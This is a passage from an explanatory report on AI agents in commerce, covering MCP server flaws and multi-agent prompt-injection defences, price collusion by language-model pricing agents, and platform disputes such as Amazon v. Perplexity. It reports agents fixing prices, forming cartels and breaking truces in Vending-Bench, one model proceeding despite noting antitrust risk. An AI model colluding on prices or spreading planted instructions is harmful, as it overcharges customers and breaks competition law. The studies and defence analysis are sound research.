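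Using AI to write servers may still affect their quality. Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All* analysed more than 19,000 MCP server repositories and estimated that 3.1% to 8.6% contain exploitable flaws. Of the repositories manually confirmed as vulnerable, 42.6% showed signs of AI-generated code. That is higher than Stein's 28%, but the two studies used different samples, and AI-written servers may differ from others in age or purpose.

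Some estimates are higher. Mitchell (2026), in *Island flags security concerns in nearly half of MCP servers*, reports that the software company Island scanned 33,563 server builds and flagged at least one concern in 49% of them. These were automated warnings, and even those Island marked for priority review were not confirmed flaws. Trend Micro's estimate is more relevant to a buyer of tools, though both companies sell security products and benefit from concern about the subject.

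The potential damage is growing. The UK AI Security Institute's *How are AI Agents used?*, a summary of Stein's study, reports 46 MCP servers that could make payments in January 2025 and more than 1,200 a year later. Publishers can sign their tools so that an agent can check who published a new version, but as with a signed agent card, the signature doesn't prove that the tool is safe.

### Defences and their limits

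Combining defences can help a lot. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tested 14 kinds of injection on a system of six agents. Four defences built into the system's design together cut the success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%. If these were the probabilities of passing an instruction on, R for an agent with ten contacts would fall from 3.12 to 0.42, and the infection would die out. With 24 contacts, R would still be just above 1. An attacker can also try repeatedly, and at 4.2% per attempt, 17 independent attempts would more likely than not succeed at least once.

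Reid and colleagues list several defences that a company can apply to messages but give no measured success rates. A filter removes hidden text and blocks suspicious passages before the agent reads them. It works better on planted instructions that resemble known ones than on unfamiliar ones. *From Component Manipulation to System Compromise* (2025), which assembled 114 malicious MCP servers for testing, reports that existing defences are less effective against new behaviour and against attacks spread over several parts of a server. A strict filter would also block some legitimate requests, because those are also instructions.

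Paraphrasing defends against planted instructions that depend on their exact wording. Another model rewrites each message, so the agent never sees the original. This probably would not have stopped the belief about whales, which the agents passed on in their own words. Rewriting can also introduce misunderstandings like the one at the start of this section, for instance by turning "arrives by 13 November" into "due on 13 November". Dates, prices and quantities are safer in fixed fields that the rewriting model cannot change.

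Tracing the origin of data helps with both invented details and infections. Each piece of text carries a tag showing its source as it passes from agent to agent. A company can then find out where a false claim started, or forbid any payment based on text from an unknown website. The method works well inside one company, but when text passes to another company, the trail ends there unless both keep the tags, and neither can normally inspect the other's logs.

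Narrow permissions limit the damage once an agent has been fooled. The shop could use one agent to read strangers' messages, with no access to money or customer records, and have it pass only a product, price and date to a second agent that places orders. Spending limits also reduce the damage. But permissions do little to stop an instruction from spreading if the agent can still write freely to others, as a negotiating agent usually must. In *Mind Viruses*, the agent that started each outbreak could only send messages.

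## When pricing agents keep prices high together

Customers of two competing shops can end up paying much more than they would if the shops' pricing agents competed hard, even if the agents never exchange messages and see only each other's prices.

### Agreement, tacit collusion and coincidence

Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road and both charge $1.90 a litre. The owners may have phoned each other and agreed on that price, which is explicit collusion and illegal in most countries. Or they may never have spoken, but each has learned that the other matches any price cut within the hour, so neither cuts. That is tacit collusion, in which prices stay above the competitive level without any agreement. Alternatively, the stations may be competing as hard as they can. If they buy from the same refinery at the same cost, competition leads them to the same price, and both raise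 it on the morning the refinery raises its own.

Shared pricing software is harder to classify. If both stations rent the same program and it uses only public information, their prices may match simply because it makes similar choices for each. But if the program uses each station's private sales figures to set the other's price, it can coordinate their prices without the owners talking.

Matching prices are therefore weak evidence that two stations are keeping prices high together. The better test is whether prices are above the competitive level, at which neither station could earn more by changing its own price while the other's stayed the same. Researchers can calculate that level in a simulated market because they wrote the formula for demand, but a competition authority has to estimate the level in a real one.

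### When undercutting doesn't pay

A seller cooperating at a high price can always earn more today by undercutting, but the loss of future profit once the rival responds may stop it. Each seller earns πC per period while both collude and πN per period once both have gone back to competing. A seller that undercuts earns πD in the period when it does so. As in bargaining, the discount factor δ is the weight a seller gives to profit one period later.

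Colluding forever is worth πC/(1 − δ). Undercutting once and competing ever after is worth πD + δπN/(1 − δ). Colluding is at least as good when

δ ≥ (πD − πC)/(πD − πN)

Suppose a station earns $22 by undercutting, $15 by colluding and $10 by competing. The threshold for δ is (22 − 15)/(22 − 10) = 7/12, or about 0.58. With δ = 0.5, colluding is worth $30 and undercutting $32, so the station undercuts. With δ = 0.9, colluding is worth $150 and undercutting only $112.

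Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, extend the condition to a rival that notices an undercut only with probability ρ:

δ ≥ (πD − πC)/[(πD − πC) + ρ(πC − πN)]

If the rival notices half the time, the threshold in the example rises from 0.58 to 7/9.5, or 0.74. Collusion is therefore easier where prices are public. More sellers make it harder. If n sellers offer identical goods and the cheapest gets every customer, each colluding seller earns 1/n of the total profit but could briefly take all of it, so the threshold is 1 − 1/n. That is 0.5 for two sellers and 0.8 for five.

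A high price can last under these conditions, but sellers may not reach it. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues point out in *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) that the same theory allows many other outcomes, including ordinary competition. In 2020 Calvano and colleagues showed that Q-learning, a simple trial-and-error learning method, could reach high prices without being told to collude. But Q-learning needs long and costly training, so economists doubted that shops would use it this way. A language model can start setting prices immediately.

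### Two agents that see only prices

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) ran the main experiment with language models in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, and have since extended it with newer models. Two GPT-4 agents sold similar products, and each set its price once per period for 300 periods. Each agent saw both sellers' prices for the last 100 periods, but only its own sales and profit. It could leave notes for itself but could not contact the other agent. The researchers didn't mention collusion in its instructions or tell it that its competitor was software.

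Each unit cost $1 to make. If the sellers charge p₁ and p₂, the first one sells

q₁ = 100 × e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

The 1 in the denominator represents customers who buy nothing. A cheaper seller gets more customers, but not all of them. At the competitive price of $1.47, each seller earns about $22 per period. A monopolist that owned both sellers would charge $1.92 and earn about $34 from each. If one seller charged the monopoly price, the other could undercut it and earn about $41 for one period. Putting these profits into the first condition gives a threshold of only 0.39, so even fairly impatient sellers could keep the monopoly price.

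Fish and colleagues tested two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs each. Both told the agent to maximise long-run profit and explore different strategies. The first added that it "should not take actions which undermine profitability". The second encouraged riskier experiments and mentioned that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". A shopkeeper could easily write either sentence without thinking about collusion. With the second version, prices in the last 50 periods averaged $1.69, about halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices. With the first version, prices were even higher, sometimes above the monopoly price, and total profits were close to a monopolist's.

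The agents' notes suggest why the wording mattered. Agents with the first version wrote more about avoiding price wars. To test whether this affected prices, Fish and colleagues went back to early periods in the runs, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war and let it choose its price again. The price rose by about 4 cents on average, while a sentence about undercutting lowered it by about the same amount.

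There is less evidence that the agents punished each other. When a rival cut its price by 10 cents, agents with the first version cut theirs by only about 1 cent on average in the next period, and those with the second version barely responded. Fish and colleagues consider this consistent with a system of rewards and punishments. But a punishment that mild would hardly deter a seller who understood it, so the agents' own caution may have done more to keep prices high. A larger cut by the rival might have provoked a stronger response.

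### Dividing products and bidding low

Sellers can also avoid competition by staying out of each other's markets. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (Lin, Ojha and colleagues, 2024) tested this in a Cournot market, where firms choose how much to produce and the total determines the price. Two firms could each make two products. One firm's unit costs were 40 for the first product and 50 for the second, and the other firm's were the reverse. The price of each product was 100 minus half its total quantity.

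If these firms compete, both make both products and each product sells for about 63. If each firm makes only its cheaper product and behaves as a monopolist, the price is 70. In a representative run with GPT-4.1, the firms split the products completely. Customers got 73% of the benefit they would have had under competition, close to the 67% they would have had under full monopoly.

A firm could have earned 200 more in one round by re-entering its rival's market. If the rival had then gone back to competing, the firm would have lost 356 in every later round, so staying out is more profitable for any discount factor δ above 0.36. Neither firm ever returned to a market it had left.

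The firms split the market even when the costs were 49 and 50. Some specialisation is good business when each firm has a product it can make more cheaply, but that cost difference is too small to explain the split. Lin and colleagues tested six models and found that many could divide the market, but only a few also cut production enough to hurt customers. In every test, the competing firms used the same model. The setting has since become a test for controls on collusion, and *Institutional AI* (2026) uses it as the target for a replication.

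Buyers can collude too, by bidding low. Fish and colleagues had two agents bid repeatedly for an item that was worth the same to both, with the winner paying its own bid. Competition should push the bids up to the item's full value. The agents bid roughly the full value and earned almost nothing when told in their instructions that higher bids win more often, but when told that lower bids mean lower payments, each made an average profit of 11.5% of the item's value, at the auctioneer's expense.

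### How far the results depend on the set-up

These experiments arguably make collusion easy, because there are only two sellers, both run on the same model, demand is stable and the instructions may nudge the sellers towards high prices. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 change one of these conditions at a time.

A newer model also kept prices high. In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, using the instructions that had produced the higher prices. The average price was $1.79, 22% above the competitive level. Prices also stayed high when the two sellers' products differed in quality, and when the sellers had different versions of the instructions.

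Keppo and colleagues tested the number of sellers, using the same demand formula and an open-source DeepSeek model with 32 billion parameters. They report that two sellers priced 22% above the competitive level, three 36%, four 11% and five only 3%, and they conclude that having more sellers breaks up collusion. But they measure every group against $1.47, which is the competitive price for two sellers. With more sellers, the same formula gives a lower one:

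| Sellers | Average price | Competitive price for that number | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.80 | $1.47 | 22% |
| 3 | $2.00 | $1.37 | 46% |
| 4 | $1.63 | $1.33 | 23% |
| 5 | $1.51 | $1.31 | 15% |

The three sellers reached exactly the price a monopolist with three products would charge. The five sellers never settled on a stable price. The $1.51 is the average of their lowest price in the last round, so most of them charged more. Extra sellers seem to weaken collusion once there are more than three, but five were too few to bring prices down to the competitive level within 1,000 rounds.

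Some differences between the sellers also lowered prices. When one of two agents pursued only immediate profit, prices were 10% above the competitive level instead of 22%. When one had no access to its rival's past prices, they were 7% above it. Pairing a language model with a Q-learning program left prices 2 to 8% above it, because the Q-learning program did not respond to the other agent's attempts to keep prices steady. A difference in model size had little effect. When a model with 14 billion parameters was paired with the larger one, prices took longer to settle but were still 21% above the competitive level.

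The same changes did less when Keppo and colleagues switched to GPT-5-mini. Two patient agents charged $2.31, which is 57% above the competitive price and well above the monopoly price. The markup over the competitive price was 36% with one impatient agent and 42% with one that lacked price data. These agents were not very good at colluding, however. At $2.31, the formula gives each seller a profit of about $24 on Fish and colleagues' scale, hardly more than the $22 from competing. Keppo and colleagues ran each condition only five times, so the exact figures are uncertain.

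Telling GPT-5-mini to avoid collusion lowered the price to $1.04 when both agents were patient. That is below the competitive price and barely above the $1 cost, so a firm that added the instruction would give up nearly all its profit. Keppo and colleagues concede that firms may have little incentive to add such an instruction, and that an authority might not be able to check whether they had added it.

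Bichler and colleagues compared two ways for sellers to set prices with models. In their main market the goods are identical and the cheapest seller wins every customer, so competition should push prices almost down to cost. Agents that saw a full list of past prices and chose a new price every period kept prices high. Other agents received a summary of past results and chose a set of prices, with a probability for each, to use over the next 25 periods. When these agents faced each other, prices fell towards the competitive level. This second method also needs far fewer calls to a model, so a seller of cheap goods might choose it just to save money.

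When agents with different set-ups competed, prices could also move in cycles. One agent kept its price high while the other learned to price slightly below it. The first occasionally cut its price briefly to win back customers, then raised it again. Both prices could stay above cost even as they differed and changed, so an authority that looked only for steady, identical prices would miss this pattern.

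Stable demand remains the least tested condition. Fish and colleagues varied demand at random, but so little that the competitive and monopoly prices moved by no more than 0.1%. Real shops run out of stock, face new competitors and can't always tell whether sales fell because a rival cut its price or because of bad weather. These experiments also use formulas to represent customers. *Institutional AI* describes work by Affonso in which platforms and sellers independently learned to exploit the biases of customers' shopping agents.

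There is no field evidence on language models, although Fish and colleagues note that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu have adopted generative AI for pricing. The best-known field evidence concerns older software at German petrol stations. Keppo and colleagues cite Assad and colleagues' finding that margins there rose only when all the local competitors had adopted algorithmic pricing. One would expect this if the programs were responding to each other, and it also fits the experiments in which mixed groups of sellers colluded less.

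### When agents can write to each other

Two sellers that can't exchange messages have to find a common price by trial and error, which took Keppo and colleagues' agents about 195 rounds. With messages, one seller can propose a price immediately. A seller can also explain that a price cut was a clearance sale and not an attempt to undercut the other, which may prevent a price war. And the two can agree on matters that prices don't reveal, such as which seller will stock which product. Messages do not remove the temptation to undercut, though, since a seller can promise to charge $2 and then charge $1.90.

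People use such messages to collude even when, in theory, collusion should fail. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) cites an experiment by Fonseca and Normann in which people who could talk sustained collusion in games where reasoning back from the last round rules it out. Communication seems to help language models collude too. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) tested agents, mainly running on GPT-4.1, in a market where both buyers and sellers post offers. Sellers colluded significantly more when they could write to one another. Regulatory oversight reduced collusion, but pressure from an authority figure to make more profit made sellers collude sooner and more strongly.

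*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026), a study of AI agents that run shops, counts a message between competitors as explicit collusion only if it proposes or accepts specific terms on retail matters, such as prices or who serves which customers, and would harm outsiders. It treats ordering stock together or sharing a supplier's contact details as neutral. A coded hint counts as tacit collusion if a reasonable competitor would change its retail strategy because of it. Economists usually use "tacit collusion" for coordination that requires no messages, because firms need only watch one another's prices.

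The best-known test with open communication is Vending-Bench Arena, run by the AI safety company Andon Labs. Each model manages a simulated vending machine for a year at the same location as its competitors, and the agents can email, trade and send each other money. Futurism reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel to fix prices. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 still joined cartels, but less than earlier models. Claude Fable 5 did not show this improvement. According to *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Fable 5 was the only model to initiate price collusion in a round against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' other business simulations.

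These deals can be fragile. In a July 2026 round, GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price schemes and then broke 11 truces across all runs, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. Opus 5 recognised at one point that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, but later moved towards similar arrangements. GPT-5.6 Sol finished first with about $7,400 and Opus 5 second with about $7,000, TechFeed reports.

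The simulation's rules partly explain both the cartels and the betrayals. The simulation ends after a year, so nobody can punish an agent that cheats on the last day. Agents also try to beat one another. *Andon Labs*, a web page that summarises the company's tests, quotes instructions from the round with Claude Mythos Preview that threatened less profitable agents with shutdown. Few real shops would write such instructions, though many set demanding profit targets. The Arena shows that these models can propose and break price agreements without anyone suggesting it, but its results can't be used to estimate how often they would do so for a real business.

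### Why the law looks for an agreement

The Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. European Union law prohibits agreements between competitors and "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly cooperate without a formal agreement. Under both systems, a firm may still look at its competitors' prices and adapt to them on its own.

An email in which two agents agree on a minimum price resembles the evidence in an ordinary cartel case, even though no person wrote it. Fish and colleagues' agents left no such evidence. Each had a lawful instruction to maximise profit and responded to prices that anyone could see. A court could hardly forbid a shop to look at its competitor's prices, and if it ordered the shop to "price competitively", it would have to work out the right price and keep updating it.

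Sellers also can't rely on asking the model whether it will collude. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller into collusion, the answer was no, but GPT-4 agents still kept prices high. The sellers could therefore all be acting in good faith. In May 2026 Daniel Glad, a senior antitrust official for criminal enforcement at the US Justice Department, warned companies that they would need to understand their pricing technology. "'The model did it' is not compliance," he said, in remarks that Fish and colleagues quote. He was telling firms to investigate their agents, but his warning doesn't make tacit collusion illegal.

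Authorities have had more success where competitors share a supplier. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords, and in August 2024 the Justice Department sued it for using landlords' private data to align their rents. Under a settlement the two sides proposed in November 2025, RealPage's software may not use competitors' private data when it recommends a rent, and any private data used to train its models must be at least 12 months old. RealPage did not admit wrongdoing. Keppo and colleagues found that agents colluded less when one of them could not see the other's prices, and they see this as support for the theory behind the case. But the agents in their experiment used past prices, which many shops publish, while the settlement deals with private data.

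California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, also targets shared software. It defines a common pricing algorithm as a method, used by two or more parties, that draws on competitors' data to influence prices. The law bans using one as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade and coercing anyone into adopting a price that one recommends. It also makes suing easier, because a complaint no longer has to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action. Two shops that separately adopt the same language model could fall within the definition if their agents use each other's prices, but they would not break this law without a conspiracy or coercion.

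An authority could instead run the agents against each other in a simulated market and compare their prices with the competitive level. Bichler and colleagues' results show that such a test would have to copy the whole set-up, including how often the agent changes its price, what history it sees and whom it competes against. A seller could pass with one set-up and then switch to another without changing the model or its instructions.

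## Competition between specialised products, general assistants and platforms

A shop can set its prices well and still lose money if another company's agent decides which shops the customer considers. Several kinds of company are competing to make that decision. Specialised products are built with detailed knowledge of one trade, such as freight booking or claims handling. A general assistant such as Muse draws on information about its user. Platforms such as Amazon hold the accounts, stock or data that the others need. One company can have more than one role, as Amazon does with its shopping assistant Rufus and Meta does with Muse and WhatsApp.

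### Who keeps the margin on a hotel room

Suppose a traveller would pay $200 for a room in a seaside town where two inns suit her equally well. The first inn would accept $140 and the second $150, but both list their rooms at $200. She uses a hotel booking site, the specialised product in this trade, which charges the inn a 15% commission. If she picks the first inn, the site earns $30 and the inn keeps the other $30 of the $60 surplus.

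Now suppose she asks a general assistant to book for her and accepts whatever it picks. The assistant can offer her booking to whichever inn pays the higher fee. The second inn can afford up to $50, so the first has to pay slightly more than that and keeps about $10. In general, if the best supplier has a margin of m₁ before fees and the next best has m₂, the assistant can take about m₂. The best supplier keeps only m₁ − m₂, its advantage over its closest rival. The assistant captures most of the margin because it makes the choice, even though it owns no rooms and may know little about hotels.

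The booking site could still sell the assistant information about which inns overbook, or a contract that guarantees refunds. But the assistant will pay only for what it can't get elsewhere. If three sites offer the same rooms and information, their fees fall towards their costs, while a site with the last free rooms in town can charge a lot.

The assistant could instead ask the inns to compete on price. The first inn would then win at just under $150, saving the traveller about $50. The inn keeps about $10 either way, so the other $50 goes to whichever party the assistant serves. If the traveller can easily try a second assistant, that limits how much the first can keep. But Anthropic's office market suggests that people don't reliably notice when an agent serves them badly.

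These figures are invented, but sellers already pay heavily to influence what people choose. Amazon earned $68.6 billion from advertising in 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *Amazon Wins US Court Order Blocking Perplexity's AI Shopping Bots*. Brands pay for prominent places in its search results, and those places are worth less if an agent does the searching. Andrew Frank, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, says in Marketing Brew's *What the Perplexity-Amazon lawsuit could mean for digital advertising* (2026) that agents could also weaken shops' direct relationships with their customers. He compares the shops to news publishers, which lost readers to search engines' AI answers and may come to depend on licence fees.

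### Agents on one side, people on the other

Agents make it easy to ask for a quote, but a person may still have to answer. Suppose a freight operator's agent phones 50 trucking companies about a load, where a person would have phoned five. If each call takes a dispatcher four minutes, the companies together spend 200 minutes on the calls, and only one of them gets the job. An agent that answers the phone then starts to look worth buying, so agents on one side of a trade can prompt the other side to adopt them.

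In freight and procurement, companies on one side of the deal have clearly begun using agents, but HappyRobot's freight agents and Pactum's purchasing agents still deal mostly with people. Given the costs, it is reasonable to predict that suppliers will respond with agents of their own, but there is still little evidence of this.

Medical billing in the United States has more automation on both sides. A hospital sends an insurer a claim with a code for each treatment, and the insurer pays it, reduces it or refuses it. The hospital can then appeal. An appeal with a 20% chance of recovering $200 is worth $40, so a hospital won't file one that costs $50 in staff time. If software can write it for $2, the hospital will file every such appeal. The insurer then has a reason to automate its own reviews, and cheaper reviews let it question more claims.

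In 2025 the billing software company Waystar introduced a generative AI tool that drafts hospitals' appeals against refused claims. Insurers had automated earlier, with simpler software. ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023) reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna refused more than 300,000 claims in two months after an algorithm had flagged them, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the article's account of its process. Since January 2025, California has required a licensed clinician to make any decision to refuse care as medically unnecessary, though Cigna's case suggests that a clinician's signature may involve little judgement. The hospitals' and insurers' tools produce claims, letters and refusals, but do not bargain with each other.

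A hospital and an insurer that both use agents to dispute bills may gain nothing overall. The treatment has already taken place, so the dispute mostly moves money between them. If each spends $5 a claim on agents whose effects cancel out, both are $5 worse off per claim, but neither can safely stop first. Agents are more promising in freight, because a faster search can fill a lorry that would otherwise have driven home empty.

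### Letting agents in or keeping them out

A company that holds something an agent needs can give the agent access, as Walmart does within its spending limits. This brings in orders from the assistant's users, but the company may come to depend on those orders, and the assistant's provider may then demand a fee. The company can also charge for access, to replace lost advertising revenue or cover the cost of serving the assistant.

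A company that blocks agents, as Delta and United do, loses little business if its customers will come anyway, but an inn that did so would lose bookings to a similar inn next door. Amazon is in a stronger position because an assistant that can't shop there is less useful.

A platform can also favour its own agent. Marketing Brew reports that in October 2025, while Amazon was developing its agent Rufus, chief executive Andy Jassy told investors that Amazon was talking to other companies about their agents and expected to work with some over time. Amazon therefore seems to want to choose which agents it works with rather than exclude them all.

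Some companies buy a product they lack. In June 2026 SpaceX, which had merged with Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February, announced a $60 billion deal for Cursor, a popular AI tool for programmers. The purchase gave it a coding agent to compete with products from Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google, according to Fortune (2026).

### How Cursor nearly lost a supplier

Cursor was a specialised product that depended on its competitors. It bought models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which also sold coding agents, and programmers liked it partly because they could choose between the models. Once SpaceX owned Cursor, those suppliers were selling to a much larger rival.

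SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August, and on 28 August OpenAI gave notice that it would end its contract with Cursor. A clause gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), OpenAI proposed a cut-off on 12 November, the longest notice the contract allowed, and said it would supply no future models in the meantime. OpenAI said that other companies of Musk's had broken its terms, so it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to them. That may have been a real concern, but OpenAI also competed with Cursor and had just fought a lawsuit that Musk brought against it.

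Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell responded that OpenAI's models served about 5% of user traffic. He added that Cursor had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure for our business", according to The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* (2026). Users could have switched to another company's models or paid OpenAI directly, although direct access would not have worked with Cursor's autocomplete or background agents. They could also have installed OpenAI's own coding agent inside Cursor, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) explains. Programmers would then still have worked in Cursor, but OpenAI would have taken over the more valuable part of the relationship with them.

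The cut-off never took effect. On 12 November OpenAI extended access without setting a new date, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had by then renamed Cursor to Grok Build. Grok Build keeps OpenAI's models and gains the GPT-6 family, including Astra, according to *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). The agreement also includes stronger protections governing how SpaceX may use the models and their outputs. The companies have not published the financial terms.

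OpenAI did not explain its change of mind. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* repeats unconfirmed suggestions from TechCrunch that OpenAI wanted more revenue before its stock market listing and that SpaceX hoped to rent data centre space to OpenAI. The dependence was mutual, since OpenAI would have lost a route to many programmers. A small company that relied on one model for all its traffic would have had less bargaining power.

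### Amazon v. Perplexity

Unlike Cursor, which had a contract with OpenAI, the AI search company Perplexity had no agreement with Amazon that allowed its agent to shop there. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can log in to a user's Amazon account and place orders. Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* reports Amazon's claim that Perplexity agreed in 2024 to pause shopping by agents, then brought it back with Comet disguised as an ordinary Chrome browser. Amazon also says that it requires agents to identify themselves and that other AI companies have respected its right to control access, according to MediaPost's *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon*.

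On 4 November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity in San Francisco for computer fraud (Bloomberg Law, *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff*, 2025). Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking. It had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, or exceeded its authorisation, and obtained information by doing so, and that there was a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. Users had given Perplexity's Comet browser access to their accounts, but Amazon had told Perplexity to keep it out.

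District Judge Maxine Chesney sided with Amazon in March 2026, finding strong evidence that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", NDTV Profit reports. She issued a preliminary injunction, which applies until the court decides the case. It required Perplexity to stay out of the password-protected parts of Amazon's site and destroy its copies of Amazon's data. Chesney delayed the order for a week so that Perplexity could appeal, and it remained on hold during the appeal, according to *US court overturns Amazon injunction against Perplexity AI* (Vimal, 2026). Comet therefore seems never to have had to leave those parts of the site.

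On 4 August, three judges of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, overturned the injunction. Their ruling was the first by a federal appeals court to apply the hacking law to an AI agent, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

Their reasoning started from how Comet works, according to Rijo's *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (2026). The browser runs on the user's computer, where it requests a page from Amazon and displays it. The assistant sends a screenshot to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the page but never contact Amazon's servers directly.

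The hacking law punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer. The judges read "whoever" to mean a person, so it does not cover the assistant. They also followed a Supreme Court decision, *Van Buren v. United States*, under which accessing a computer means entering it or part of it. On this reading, the customer enters Amazon's computers using the assistant as a tool, while Perplexity only receives screenshots and sends instructions. Amazon's claim under California's computer crime law failed for the same reason, even though that law may define access more broadly.

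Amazon had argued that the agent exists on Perplexity's system and sends and receives the messages, even if they pass through the user's computer, according to MLex's *Amazon files reply supporting injunction in US case against Perplexity AI* (2025). Perplexity compared the assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in an address at checkout. The court did not decide which comparison was better. Perplexity's is weak in one respect, because a browser that fills in an address does not choose what to buy, but the judges were deciding who enters Amazon's computers. Two assistants that do the same job for a shopper could therefore get different results in court if only one of them contacts the shop from its maker's servers.

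The appeals court decided only that Amazon was unlikely, on the evidence so far, to succeed in using computer crime laws to keep out agents that run on a shopper's machine. Rijo's summary goes too far in stating that Amazon "cannot rely on" those laws. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) describes the ruling as limited to "the facts presented". The court sent the case back to the district court, where Amazon could still rely on other grounds, such as its terms of use. The ruling does not force Amazon to serve agents, so Amazon can still block them by technical means.

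The opinion stated that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology". Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Comet "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

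Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, the day after it began blocking Muse. Constantin reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) that Amazon now relied on contract law and accused Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something contradicted by evidence from Perplexity's own servers. If Amazon can show that the judges misunderstood how Comet works, it may be able to reopen the question of who accesses its site.

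Perplexity asked the district court to dismiss the new complaint. *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that, at a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about actions by Perplexity's own employees, might be viable. An employee is a person, so the argument that a tool cannot access a computer would not protect Perplexity against that claim. On 1 December the judge dismissed part of the complaint but let Amazon's claims about Comet on iPhones and iPads proceed, according to *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026). If Comet works differently on those devices, the August ruling may not cover it. The case continues, and no court has finally decided whether Perplexity broke the law.

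### Rival assistants on WhatsApp

Meta refused Amazon's request to remove Amazon from Muse, but it has tried to keep other companies' assistants off WhatsApp, which it owns. AI companies had been offering chatbots there through an interface Meta built for businesses to message their customers. In October 2025 Meta changed its terms to exclude companies whose main service on WhatsApp was an AI assistant, giving existing ones until 15 January 2026 to leave. An airline could still use a bot to answer its own passengers, and Meta's own assistant stayed. Meta argued that the chatbots strained a system it had designed for another purpose.

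Competition authorities treated this as a possible abuse of a dominant position, in which a company uses its power in one market to shut rivals out of another. In December 2025 Italy's authority ordered Meta to suspend the new terms while it investigated, and the European Commission opened its own case. In February 2026 the Commission told Meta it intended to order temporary access for rivals. The next month Meta offered to let rivals back in across Europe for a year if they paid a fee.

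A fee can cover a real cost or effectively ban rivals. At a hypothetical 5 cents a message, a 30-message conversation would cost a rival $1.50, which is hard to recover from a user of a free assistant. Meta's own assistant would be exempt, or its fees would go back to Meta. To judge such a fee, an authority would have to know how much it costs Meta to carry the messages. It would also have to decide how much rivals need WhatsApp, since they can offer their own apps but people may not open a separate app to ask a quick question.

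Amazon's suit was about hacking, so the appeals court did not have to decide whether Amazon is dominant. Perplexity did argue on appeal that the ban was meant to stifle AI rivals, according to Law360's *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026). A shop could win a hacking case and still have to admit agents under competition law, or lose and still be free to exclude them.

### The case for open markets

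In economics, a transaction cost is the cost of finding a supplier, agreeing terms and making sure both sides keep to them. If a desk is $20 cheaper at another shop but takes half an hour to find, someone who values her time at $50 an hour is better off not looking. An agent that could search for 50 cents would save her $19.50. Her usual shop would then have to lower its price or offer something better, but only if her agent has access to both shops.

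Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect agents to reduce transaction costs sharply. They also expect new problems, such as congestion when agents send too many requests, and sellers making prices harder to compare. They leave open whether people will be better off overall. Rothschild, Mobius and colleagues (2025), in *The Agentic Economy*, distinguish unscripted dealings, in which two agents can discuss almost anything, from unrestricted ones, in which an agent may deal with any business. Language models can make the first kind possible, but the second depends on how companies and governments organise the market. The alternative to unrestricted dealings is a set of walled gardens, in which each large company's agents deal only with approved partners.

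Open access would not be enough if agents accepted the first tolerable offer, as many did in Magentic Marketplace, but it might still help by letting better agents compete for users. It also has value beyond shopping. The Knight First Amendment Institute and two civil liberties groups told the Ninth Circuit that Amazon's reading of the hacking laws would discourage journalists and researchers from collecting information from websites (Knight Institute, *Amazon v. Perplexity AI*, 2026).

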